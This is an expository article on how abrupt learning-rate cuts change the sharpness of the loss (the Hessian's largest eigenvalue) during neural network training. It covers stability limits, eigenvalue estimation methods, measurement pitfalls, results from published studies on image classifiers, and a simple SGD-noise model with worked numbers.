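# How step decays of the learning rate change the sharpness of the loss in neural network training

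## What sharpness is and how it is measured during training

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, often millions of them, in small steps to reduce its errors on a set of examples. The learning rate, η, sets the size of these steps. Many runs use step decay, which means they begin with a large learning rate and later cut it abruptly, often by a factor of ten. Sharpness measures how steeply the error curves upward when the weights shift slightly from their current values in the worst direction.

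Studies disagree about whether cutting the learning rate raises or lowers sharpness. The common intuition was that sharpness should rise, because smaller steps can fit into narrower places. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) found that it fell in an image classifier. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that it rose, as did *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) in language models. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2018) reported both outcomes, from runs that differed only in how long the network trained before the cut. These papers did not all measure the same quantity in the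 same way, so much of the comparison depends on how each one defines sharpness.

### Loss, gradient and the training step

The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does, averaged over the training examples. Squared loss is the squared difference between the network's outputs and the target values. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, turns the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The loss on an example is then −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. This is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and close to 0 when p is close to 1.

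The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one entry per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ). Evaluating the gradient over the whole training set at every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples instead. The number of examples in the batch is the batch size, which is 128 in many of the experiments on image classifiers. The batch gradient differs from the full gradient by a random amount, called the SGD noise. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the covariance of this noise is roughly proportional to one over the batch size.

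Practitioners rarely use plain SGD. Momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, v ← βv + ∇L, and steps along v, with β usually set to 0.9. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which under plain SGD is equivalent to adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss (L2 regularisation). A batch normalisation layer shifts and rescales its inputs so that they have mean zero and variance one over the current batch. Practitioners mostly train language models with Adam or AdamW. Adam uses momentum and also divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. AdamW adds weight decay to Adam.

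### Step decay and its alternatives

A typical step schedule for an image classifier holds the learning rate at 0.1, then at 0.01, then at 0.001, but the timing of the cuts varies. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, trained for 180 epochs (passes through the data) and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 80 and 120, while Ghorbani and colleagues made tenfold cuts after 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 steps. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, give an example with a cut every 30 epochs. In their learning curves, performance jumps shortly after each cut, which explains why the method caught on.

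Cosine decay lowers the learning rate gradually, without a sudden drop. The rate follows ½η₀(1 + cos(πt/T)), where η₀ is the starting value, t the current step and T the last one, and it reaches a tenth of η₀ about four-fifths of the way through. Warmup-stable-decay, common for language models, raises the rate briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, used a hybrid schedule that kept the rate constant for half the run, lowered it linearly to 1 per cent of its starting value by the 90 per cent mark, and held it there.

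Step decay is the most convenient of these schedules for studying how the learning rate affects sharpness. The weights are nearly the same just before and just after a cut, so a quick change in sharpness has few explanations other than the cut. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls while the network is also getting better at its task, so their effects on sharpness are hard to separate.

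### The Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and its trace

The gradient gives the slope of the loss. Curvature is in the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a small shift δ of the weights,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Moving a distance s along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by ½λs², in addition to the change due to the slope. If the eigenvalue is large and positive, the loss curves steeply upward in that direction. If it is near zero, the loss barely curves, and if it is negative, the loss curves downward. Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue, λmax. Cohen and colleagues use the word only in this sense and warn that other work uses it for other quantities.

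The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and it need not move with the largest. When a Hessian is diagonal its eigenvalues are simply the diagonal entries, so a network with four weights is enough to show the difference:

| Diagonal entries | Sharpness | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 103 |
| 100, 30, 30, 30 | 100 | 190 |
| 50, 20, 20, 13 | 50 | 103 |

The second row has the same sharpness as the first, but its trace, which measures total curvature, is nearly twice as large. The third row has the same trace as the first but half the sharpness. A report that "curvature fell" after a learning rate cut could therefore mean that either the sharpness or the trace fell.

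Negative eigenvalues also make the trace misleading, because they cancel positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier) at the end of training on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs. They found that the negative eigenvalues had almost as much total magnitude as the positive ones, 0.434 against 0.449, so the two would nearly cancel in the trace. To avoid this cancellation, Granziol reports the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues, wherever some eigenvalues are negative.

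### The stability limit

The learning rate and the curvature meet in one short calculation. Take the loss L(x) = ½λx², which has a single weight x, constant curvature λ and its minimum at zero. The gradient is λx, so a step of gradient descent leads from x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. After t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its initial value, so it shrinks to zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. For positive λ, this means λ < 2/η. The limit on λ is therefore 20 at a learning rate η of 0.1, 200 at 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001.

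If the sharpness is below 1/η, the weight moves toward the minimum from one side. If it is between 1/η and 2/η, the weight overshoots the minimum at every step but lands closer to it each time. If it is above 2/η, the weight overshoots and lands farther away each time, so its distance from the minimum grows without limit.

With many weights, the same argument holds separately along each eigenvector, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether gradient descent converges. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the error along the steep direction by −0.8, so the error shrinks toward zero. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and fifty steps magnify the error about nine thousand times, even though the flat direction still converges.

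Ordinary (Polyak) momentum raises the limit from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 38 instead of 20 at η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum lowers it to (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 13.6 at the same values. Weight decay barely changes the limit. Kalra and colleagues derive a limit of 2/η − γ for gradient descent with weight decay γ, which is 19.9995 at η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0005.

Because Adam rescales every weight's step, the relevant measure is the curvature after the same rescaling, called the preconditioned sharpness. Its limit is (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At β₁ = 0.9, the factor (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) is 19. Sharpness values from SGD and Adam runs are therefore not on the same scale.

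All this holds exactly for quadratics, but a network's loss is only approximately quadratic, and only near the current weights. When the sharpness crosses 2/η during full-batch gradient descent on a real network, the weights start to oscillate as the formula predicts, but then the run recovers and the sharpness hovers around that limit. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They found no such fixed level with small random batches. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the limit tenfold, but the formula doesn't determine whether the sharpness then climbs toward the new limit.

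### Estimating eigenvalues without writing down the matrix

The ResNet-32 in which Ghorbani and colleagues saw the spectrum contract is a small network, with about 460,000 weights. Even so, its Hessian H has some 210 billion entries and would fill roughly 850 gigabytes, so nobody computes it. The standard methods instead use Hessian-vector products, which give the product Hv for a chosen vector v without forming H.

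That product takes little compute. The dot product of the gradient g with v is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the weights gives exactly Hv, because v does not depend on the weights. Yao and colleagues put the computation at one backpropagation of the gradient. *Position* (2025), which presents a newer PyTorch library called curvlinops, puts it at several gradient evaluations.

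Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue of H. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the component along the top eigenvector more than the others. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1 and the starting vector has components (1, 1) along their eigenvectors, its direction is (20, 1) after one round and (400, 1) after two, which is almost the top eigenvector. For the final unit vector v, vᵀHv gives the eigenvalue. Convergence is slow when the top two eigenvalues are close together. The method also picks out the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. In practice this matters mainly at the very start of training. In Ghorbani and colleagues' ResNet-32, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at initialisation but were gone after 400 steps.

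Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H by averaging vᵀHv over many random vectors v, whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The product vᵀHv is the sum of all the terms Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ. The diagonal terms add up to the trace because vᵢ² is always 1, and the off-diagonal terms average to zero because each is equally likely to be added or subtracted. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the draw (1, 1) gives 7 and the draw (1, −1) gives 3, and their mean is the trace, 5.

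Sometimes two numbers are too few and one wants the whole distribution of eigenvalues, the spectral density. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature supplies an approximation, in these steps:

1. Draw a random vector and apply H to it m times, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This Lanczos procedure condenses H into a small m × m matrix T.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of T, which is easy at that size. They serve as sample points for the spectrum of H.
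3. Weight each point by the square of the first entry of its eigenvector in T.
4. Replace each point by a narrow bell curve, add the curves up, and average over several random starts.

Ghorbani and colleagues used m = 90. On a network of 15,910 weights, small enough to compute the true density exactly, the total gap between the estimated and true densities was about 0.0012, where each density has a total area of 1. At larger sizes, 90 Lanczos steps took about an hour on ten GPUs for the small image dataset CIFAR-10, and about 20 hours for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The estimates showed that more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues in their networks lay close to zero once training was under way, so the largest eigenvalue describes the curvature in only a tiny minority of directions.

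PyHessian, an open-source package by Yao and colleagues, provides power iteration, Hutchinson's method and Lanczos quadrature through one interface and can run across several machines. They used it on checkpoints saved throughout training, as is required to compare sharpness before and after a learning-rate cut.

Estimating sharpness with Hessian-vector products is impractical for large language models, because fast attention code such as Flash Attention typically lacks the second derivatives these products need, and the iterative methods can take hundreds of rounds. Kalra and colleagues therefore measure the critical sharpness instead. This is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss. To find η_c, they double or halve a guess until they have bracketed it, then bisect. The whole search typically takes five or six evaluations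 of the loss.

Critical sharpness is an imperfect substitute for λmax. On a quadratic loss under gradient descent, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector, so it can never exceed λmax and may be well below it. For example, if the eigenvalues are 20 and 1 and the gradient has equal components along the two eigenvectors, critical sharpness is 10.5. If the gradient then turns toward the eigenvector with eigenvalue 20, critical sharpness rises toward 20 even though the Hessian has not changed. Kalra and colleagues saw a gap of this kind in small networks under full-batch training, where λmax climbed steadily while critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then rose sharply to the limit.

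### Choices that change the reading

Two groups can apply the same algorithm to the same weights and still disagree, because "the loss" leaves several things open.

Measured sharpness depends partly on how much data is used to compute it. Ghorbani and colleagues used the entire training set and took care to remove every source of randomness from the computation. Jastrzębski and colleagues used about 5 per cent of the training set and found no benefit in using more. But a single batch is too little. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) compares spectra at identical weights in a 110-layer residual network and finds that those computed from 128 examples are much broader than those from the full data.

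Leaving batch normalisation aside, small samples overstate sharpness on average. Let q be the top eigenvector of the full Hessian. The curvature along q averages to λmax over all batches, and each batch's largest eigenvalue is at least as big as its curvature along q. The trace is correct on average. Using the same examples before and after a learning-rate cut helps, but the overestimate is not guaranteed to be the same both times.

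Regularisation also affects the measurement. An L2 penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² adds exactly γ to every eigenvalue. With γ = 0.0005 the effect on the sharpness is negligible, but across 460,000 weights the penalty adds 230 to the trace, and Yao and colleagues report traces of around 2,000 for a ResNet-32. When training had used the penalty, dropout (the random silencing of units) or data augmentation, Jastrzębski and colleagues kept them when computing the Hessian because, they argued, it should reflect the surface on which SGD moves.

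Batch normalisation makes the largest difference. In training mode the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch, while in inference mode it uses stored running averages, so the same weights have different curvature in the two modes. Granziol compared two wide residual networks, one trained with L2 regularisation and one without. The regularised network was almost 30 times as sharp as the other in training mode and nearly 1,000 times as sharp in inference mode. Jastrzębski and colleagues, who evaluated their batch-normalised ResNet-32 in inference mode, also remark on how large its eigenvalues were.

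The right mode depends on the purpose. Granziol argues for inference mode when studying generalisation, because the model makes its predictions in that mode. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) favours training mode for plotting the loss around a solution, because the layers then adjust to the shifted weights and keep the values from exploding, though it leaves the choice partly open. Training mode seems the better default for measuring the effect of a learning-rate cut, because the optimiser works on that loss surface.

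In a batch-normalised network, measured sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling the weights that feed a normalisation layer leaves the output unchanged, because the layer divides out the factor, but it halves the gradient with respect to those weights and quarters the curvature. Part of a measured change in sharpness may therefore come only from weights growing or shrinking. To compare networks with and without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues divide the largest eigenvalue by the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. This ratio does not change when all the weights are rescaled by the same factor.

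## What happened to sharpness when image classifiers had their learning rate dropped

In 2017 Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed that lower learning rates lead SGD to sharper minima. Ghorbani and colleagues reasoned that if this were right, the Hessian should have more extreme eigenvalues just after a learning-rate cut than just before it. They found the opposite, which they called "an extremely surprising result".

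### A spectrum that contracted

Ghorbani and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1. They first cut the learning rate, to 0.01, at step 40,000, after about 100 passes through the 50,000 training images. The network eventually classified 92 per cent of validation images correctly with data augmentation and about 85 per cent without.

The loss was cross-entropy with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. With ordinary cross-entropy, a network that already classifies every training image correctly can always lower the loss by making its outputs larger, so the loss never reaches a minimum. Smoothing creates a minimum by penalising this overconfidence. It also kept the loss from approaching zero after the cut, whereas in other classifiers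 the loss often does. The lowest loss in these runs was 0.509.

After the learning rate cut, the large eigenvalues were substantially smaller. The spectral density was lower at every value except in a tiny interval around zero. The area under the density is always 1, so the eigenvalues missing from the outer parts must have moved toward zero. There were at most about 46 of them, because nearly all the network's eigenvalues were already close to zero.

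This pattern means that both the sharpness and the Frobenius norm fell. The change in the trace is less certain, because the negative eigenvalues also shrank in magnitude, which pushes the trace up. The trace probably still fell, since the positive eigenvalues dominated on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the sum of their squares was about seven times that of the negative eigenvalues.

The cut also raised the stability limit tenfold, so gradient descent could have remained stable with much larger eigenvalues than before, but the eigenvalues shrank. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the spectrum was stable over time both before and after the cut, so the change is unlikely to have been a brief fluctuation.

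They offered no mechanism for the contraction, however, and plotted the two spectra without giving the largest eigenvalue before or after the cut. They also say they reproduced their results on VGG networks, an older design without residual connections, but the only VGG training run in their appendix kept the learning rate constant at 0.1, so it could not have reproduced this result. Their main ImageNet model used a smoothly decaying rate. The documented evidence for the contraction after an abrupt cut therefore comes from one architecture on one dataset.

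When a layer uses batch normalisation, growth in its weights lowers the measured curvature without changing what the network computes. The spectra from before and after the learning rate drop are not corrected for this. Weight growth seems unlikely to explain the whole contraction, however, because the weights would have to grow substantially soon after their steps had become much shorter.

### Separate runs and a single run

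The contraction is consistent with the evidence behind the 2017 hypothesis, which came from comparing the end points of separate runs. Networks that start at a low learning rate tend to be sharper than networks that start at a high one. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the sharpness of SimpleCNN, a small convolutional network, peaked on CIFAR-10 at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a rate of 0.01. Both peaks are slightly above the stability limits for plain gradient descent, 20 and 200.

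Jastrzębski and colleagues found the same ordering at the end of training. They trained a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation from three different starting rates and cut the rate tenfold whenever the validation loss had not improved for 100 epochs. The final Frobenius norm of the Hessian was 25 for a starting rate of 0.1, 324 for 0.01 and 946 for 0.005.

Training at a low learning rate from the start can produce a sharp network, while cutting the rate late in a run can make a network flatter than it was before the cut. Both networks may be training at a rate of 0.01, but they have different histories. The comparison by Ghorbani and colleagues tests the effect of a cut after long training at a high rate, which is only one reading of the claim that lower rates lead to sharper regions of the loss.

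### Early and late cuts

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a network at a learning rate of 0.1 for 10, 20, 40 or 80 epochs, then cut the rate to 0.01, and tracked both the sharpness and the Frobenius norm throughout. After the cut, curvature could grow or decay, depending on how long the first stage had lasted. A shorter first stage led to growth in both measures and to lower final validation accuracy. They do not report at which of the four lengths the direction changed or which network they used, but the paper's main experiments used SimpleCNN and a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, trained with plain SGD.

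Ghorbani and colleagues cut the learning rate after about 100 epochs, later than any of these cuts. The contraction they saw therefore fits the pattern, although their network had batch normalisation and their optimiser used momentum.

Sharpness changes during training even without a cut, which may explain part of the difference between early and late cuts. In runs at a constant learning rate of 0.1, Jastrzębski and colleagues saw the largest eigenvalues peak within the first few epochs and then decrease fairly steadily. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* places the peak on CIFAR-10 at about 60 per cent training accuracy, which a network usually passes early. By epoch 80 the sharpness had probably been falling for a long time, so some of the decrease after a cut at that point may have continued the earlier trend. The growth after an early cut is harder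 to explain this way because it runs against the trend.

A longer first stage also lowers the loss at the time of the cut, gives the weights more time to move at the high rate, and, if the total length of training is fixed, leaves less time at the low rate. Any of these could affect the sharpness afterwards. To separate their effects, one could cut the rate at the same training loss in every run, or give every run the same number of epochs after the cut.

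*SANE* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which the learning rate was cut to 0.02 at various epochs. The cuts allowed sharpness to rise, but networks whose learning rate was cut later tended to finish with lower sharpness. This trend was weaker when the initial learning rate was higher. The timing of a cut can therefore affect how much sharpness rises, as well as whether it rises at all.

### Curvature that differs between examples

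A third set of measurements concerns the Hessian variance, which is easy to mistake for sharpness. The Hessian H of the training loss is the average of the Hessians Hᵢ of the losses on the individual examples. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of H, while the Hessian variance measures how much the Hᵢ differ from one another.

Sharpness and the variance of the curvature across examples can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network has one weight and two training examples, and the loss has curvature 5 on both. The sharpness is then 5 and the variance is 0. If further training changes the curvatures to 0 and 8, the sharpness falls to 4, but the variance rises to 16. Something similar could happen when a network fits most of its examples very well while a few remain difficult.

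*Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, by Granziol, Zohren and Roberts, estimates the variance for a large network by drawing a random unit vector v, averaging ‖Hᵢv‖² over the examples and subtracting (vᵀHv)². The paper applies this to a VGG-16 with about 15 million weights and no batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The learning rate followed the hybrid schedule from *Flatness is a False Friend*, with the linear decay running from epoch 150 to epoch 270 of 300.

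The variance grew slowly at first, then explosively from epoch 161, and fell once the learning rate had settled at its low value. By the schedule's formula, the learning rate at epoch 161 was still 91 per cent of its initial value, so the explosive growth began after only a small reduction. It is hard to tell how much of that growth the reduction caused, because the network was also learning throughout the roughly 110 epochs that followed. An abrupt cut would have made it easier to separate the effect of the reduction from that of continued training.

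The variance also determines how far small batches overstate sharpness. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts show that, when the sharpness λ of the full data is large enough to stand out from the sampling noise, the largest eigenvalue on a batch is approximately

λ + Pσ²/(bλ),

where σ² is the variance per entry of the Hessian, P is the number of weights and b is the batch size with a small correction for the size of the dataset. If λ is 10 and Pσ²/b is 20, the batch gives a reading of 12. If the variance then quadruples, the reading rises to 18, although the sharpness of the full loss has not changed.

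During the VGG-16's learning rate decay, the largest eigenvalue on batches of 128 images diverged from the one on the full training set. The predicted batch values were within one standard deviation of the measured ones. Someone who measured sharpness on a single batch before and after a cut could therefore report a rise that didn't occur in the sharpness of the full training loss.

This problem does not affect the contraction that Ghorbani and colleagues saw, because they used the whole training set. It should also be small in the schedule experiment, because Jastrzębski and colleagues measured curvature on about 2,500 images. By the same formula, the error would be about a twentieth of the error from a batch of 128.

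### The measurements side by side

Several other groups have tracked curvature through training runs with step decay, but few have published figures from just before and after a learning rate cut. Yao and colleagues have spectra from both sides of their cuts, but they were studying batch normalisation and do not isolate the effect of the cuts. They report that the largest eigenvalue for a ResNet-20 at the end of training was about 150 with normalisation and 100 without it.

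In the ResNet-20 without normalisation, the eigenvalues gathered around zero early in training and spread out again later. The paper's main text puts the start of this spread at epoch 30, well before the first learning rate cut at epoch 80, but a caption in the appendix describes the eigenvalues as still centred on zero at epoch 90. The first cut could have started the spread only if the caption is right.

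| Study | Network and data | Loss | Batch normalisation | When the rate fell | Change in curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy with label smoothing | Yes | Step 40,000, about epoch 100 | Sharpness and the rest of the spectrum fell |
| Jastrzębski and colleagues, short first stage | Unnamed; mainly SimpleCNN and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 in the paper | Cross-entropy | None in the main experiments | From epoch 10 | Sharpness and Frobenius norm rose |
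| Jastrzębski and colleagues, long first stage | As above | Cross-entropy | As above | Up to epoch 80 | Sharpness and Frobenius norm could fall |
| *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | No | Gradually, epochs 150 to 270 | Hessian variance rose, then fell after epoch 270 |
| Yao and colleagues | ResNet-20 to ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Unspecified | With and without | Epochs 80 and 120 | Effect of the cuts not isolated |

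Only the first three rows show whether sharpness rose or fell after an abrupt cut. Those experiments differ in normalisation and momentum as well as timing, so the table cannot show which of these matters most. The best evidence on the effect of timing comes from comparing runs within the schedule experiment, where only the length of the first stage varied.

All these runs used small random batches. In full-batch training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness start to rise as soon as they cut the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that sharpness also rose in language models as the learning rate decayed.

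### What one run cannot show

Comparing sharpness before and after a learning rate cut in a single run doesn't isolate the effect of the cut, because sharpness can also rise or fall at a constant learning rate. Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at a fixed rate of 0.1 and found that its sharpness fell over most of training and then began to rise toward the end. If they had cut the rate during training, someone comparing sharpness before and after could easily have attributed either change to the cut.

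Ghorbani and colleagues saw stable spectra both before and after step 40,000, which is good evidence against drift in their case. A more direct test would be to copy the network at step 40,000, continue training one copy at a learning rate of 0.1 and the other at 0.01, and compare the two at each later step. Repeating this with several random seeds would also show how much the size of the contraction varies between runs.

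Even with such a control, a lower sharpness after the cut could have more than one explanation, because cutting the learning rate has several effects at once. It shortens every step, reduces the random movement from SGD noise, and raises the stability limit. The training loss also usually falls soon afterwards, which can itself change the curvature.

Increasing the batch size tenfold instead of cutting the learning rate would help to distinguish these explanations, because it reduces the SGD noise but leaves the stability limit at 2/η. If the spectrum contracted in the same way, the higher limit could not be the cause. If it did not, the shorter steps would become a more likely explanation.

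Two snapshots also don't show whether the weights moved to a different part of the loss surface or settled lower in the same part. Returning the learning rate to 0.1 after the contraction would help distinguish the two. If the old spectrum came back within a few hundred steps, the network had probably stayed in the same loss valley, and the high learning rate had been holding it in a more sharply curved part of it.

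## How SGD noise keeps the weights above the floor of a loss valley

At a high learning rate, random batches push a network's weights away from the floor of a loss valley at every step while the gradient pulls them back, so the weights stay some way up the walls. Cutting the learning rate lets them move closer to the floor. If the walls curve more sharply than the floor, this lowers the sharpness, which would be one explanation for the contraction that Ghorbani and colleagues saw.

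### The spread in one direction

Take again the loss L(x) = ½λx² along a single direction of curvature λ. Suppose each batch gradient is λx + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent from step to step. A step of SGD then moves the weight from x to

(1 − ηλ)x − ηξ.

The first term shrinks the old error, and the second adds a new random displacement. Even a weight exactly at the minimum moves to −ηξ on the next step, so it never comes to rest. If x has variance v before the step, it has variance (1 − ηλ)²v + η²σ² afterwards. The spread stops changing when these are equal, which happens at

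v = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)).

The average loss above the floor is λv/2, or ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ)). *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the formulas for v and this loss. They hold only when ηλ is below the stability limit of 2, and both v and the loss grow without bound as ηλ approaches that limit.

With λ = 10, σ² = 1 and η = 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the excess loss is 0.05. Cutting η to 0.01 lowers the variance to about 0.0005 and the excess loss to about 0.0026. Both fall by a factor of 19. A factor of 10 comes from η in the numerator, and the rest comes from 2 − ηλ, which rises from 1 to 1.9.

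The variance falls quickly after the cut, because each step multiplies the remaining gap between the variance and its new steady level by (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The variance is about 0.0017 after 10 steps, 0.0007 after 20 and 0.0005 after 30. In the ResNet-32 run of Ghorbani and colleagues, 30 steps were less than a tenth of an epoch.

Many analyses treat SGD as a continuous process, which simplifies the mathematics but drops a term. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives the exact condition for any number of weights and compares it with the continuous version. In one direction, the continuous version gives v = ησ²/(2λ). In the example, this is 0.005 before the cut, which is half the true value. After the cut, it is 5 per cent below the true value. The continuous version therefore understates how much the cut reduces the spread.

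The excess loss falls with η because SGD multiplies the noise by η before adding it to the weights. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives the excess loss when noise of a fixed variance ω² is added directly to the weights instead. It is ω²/(2η(2 − ηλ)), which grows without limit as η shrinks, because the steps toward the minimum get smaller while the noise does not. Setting ω² = η²σ² gives the formula for SGD.

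### Steep and flat directions

The same cut, from 0.1 to 0.01 with σ² = 1, has different effects in directions of different curvature:

| Curvature λ | Excess loss at η = 0.1 | Excess loss at η = 0.01 | Steps to complete 90 per cent of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 1,151 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.0025 | 115 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.0026 | 11 |
| 19 | 0.500 | 0.0028 | 6 |

Well below the stability limit, the excess loss is close to ησ²/4 regardless of the curvature. In a steeper valley, the weight stays closer to the floor, but the loss rises faster with distance, and the two effects cancel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, compare this to the equipartition theorem in physics, under which every vibrating part of a system in thermal equilibrium has the same average energy, regardless of how stiff its spring is. The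 learning rate corresponds to temperature.

They also analyse an abrupt cut from η_A to η_B. The excess loss approaches its new level exponentially, with the gap after t steps proportional to exp(−2λη_B t). A deeper cut leads to a lower final loss but a slower approach to it, because the decay rate is proportional to the new learning rate. In this model, the schedule that lowers the loss fastest in a single direction balances these effects by halving the learning rate at once and then lowering it gradually, as (η/2)/(1 + t/t_h), where t_h = 2/(λη).

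The excess loss is split equally among directions only if the noise is equal in every direction, which is doubtful for classifiers. Xing and colleagues point out that, under cross-entropy, the covariance of the gradients on individual examples nearly equals the Hessian close to a minimum. The noise is then larger in steeper directions. If σ² = cλ, with c constant, the variance becomes cη/(2 − ηλ). When ηλ is small, this variance is almost the same in every direction, and the excess loss is roughly proportional to λ. Most of the loss removed by a cut in the learning rate then comes from the steepest directions.

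### Where the batch size enters

With batches of B examples, σ² = s²/B, where s² is the noise variance for a single example, so

v = ηs²/(Bλ(2 − ηλ)).

*Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the version for many weights and shows that a steady spread exists when η is below 2/λmax.

When ηλ is small, only the ratio η/B matters, so a tenfold larger batch has nearly the same effect on the spread as a tenfold lower learning rate. Nearer the stability limit, cutting the learning rate reduces the spread more than enlarging the batch does. In the direction with λ = 10, the larger batch lowers the excess loss from 0.05 to 0.005, while the cut lowers it to 0.0026. With λ = 19, the excess loss is 0.05 after the larger batch and 0.0028 after the cut. Replacing the cut with a larger batch should therefore lower the loss less, even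 if noise is the only cause of the drop.

### On a quadratic, the Hessian does not change

The second derivative of ½λx² is λ at every x, so in the worked example the sharpness is 10 both before and after the cut, even though the cut removes about 95 per cent of the excess loss. The sharpness of a quadratic also stays the same with any number of weights, because its Hessian is constant. A sudden fall in the loss after a cut is therefore not evidence that the sharpness changed.

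The loss can behave quite realistically even when the Hessian is constant. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies regression with squared loss and a model that is linear in its weights, so its Hessian never changes. Each step adds noise in proportion to η², and later steps gradually erase it. How much remains depends on the sum of the learning rates of those later steps. The model has directions of many different curvatures, and noise lasts longer in the flat ones, so the total noise from a step fades as a power of that sum rather than exponentially.

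Li and colleagues then solve for the schedule with the lowest final loss. For targets that are easy to learn, the best schedule decays the learning rate from the start. For hard targets, it keeps the learning rate at the highest stable value for most of the run and decays it near the end, much like warmup-stable-decay. A late decay can therefore help without any change in sharpness.

### Walls that steepen or flatten

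The spread of the weights can affect sharpness only if curvature depends on position. The simplest way to illustrate this is to add a quartic term to the loss:

L(x) = ½λx² + κx⁴/24.

The curvature at x is now λ + κx²/2, and its average over the spread is about λ + κv/2. If κ is positive, the walls steepen with distance from the floor, and a cut lowers the average curvature. If κ is negative, the walls flatten, and a cut raises it. With the values from the worked example:

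| κ | Average curvature at η = 0.1 | Average curvature at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.0 | 10.05 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| −200 | 9.0 | 9.95 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a network. They are calculated with the variance for the pure quadratic, which is a fair approximation while the quartic term is small. With κ = −200, the loss starts to fall beyond x = 0.55, but that is more than five standard deviations from the floor.

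In a network, sharpness could change by much more than 10 per cent, because movement in one direction can also change the curvature in another, and many such weak effects could add up. Let κᵢⱼ be the fourth derivative of the loss taken twice along direction i and twice along direction j. If movements in different directions are uncorrelated, the average curvature along i is about λᵢ + ½Σⱼκᵢⱼvⱼ. Fifty directions with κᵢⱼ = 20 and vⱼ = 0.01 would together add 5 to a curvature of 10. If the cut reduced each variance vⱼ as in the worked example, the average curvature would fall from 15 to about 10.3.

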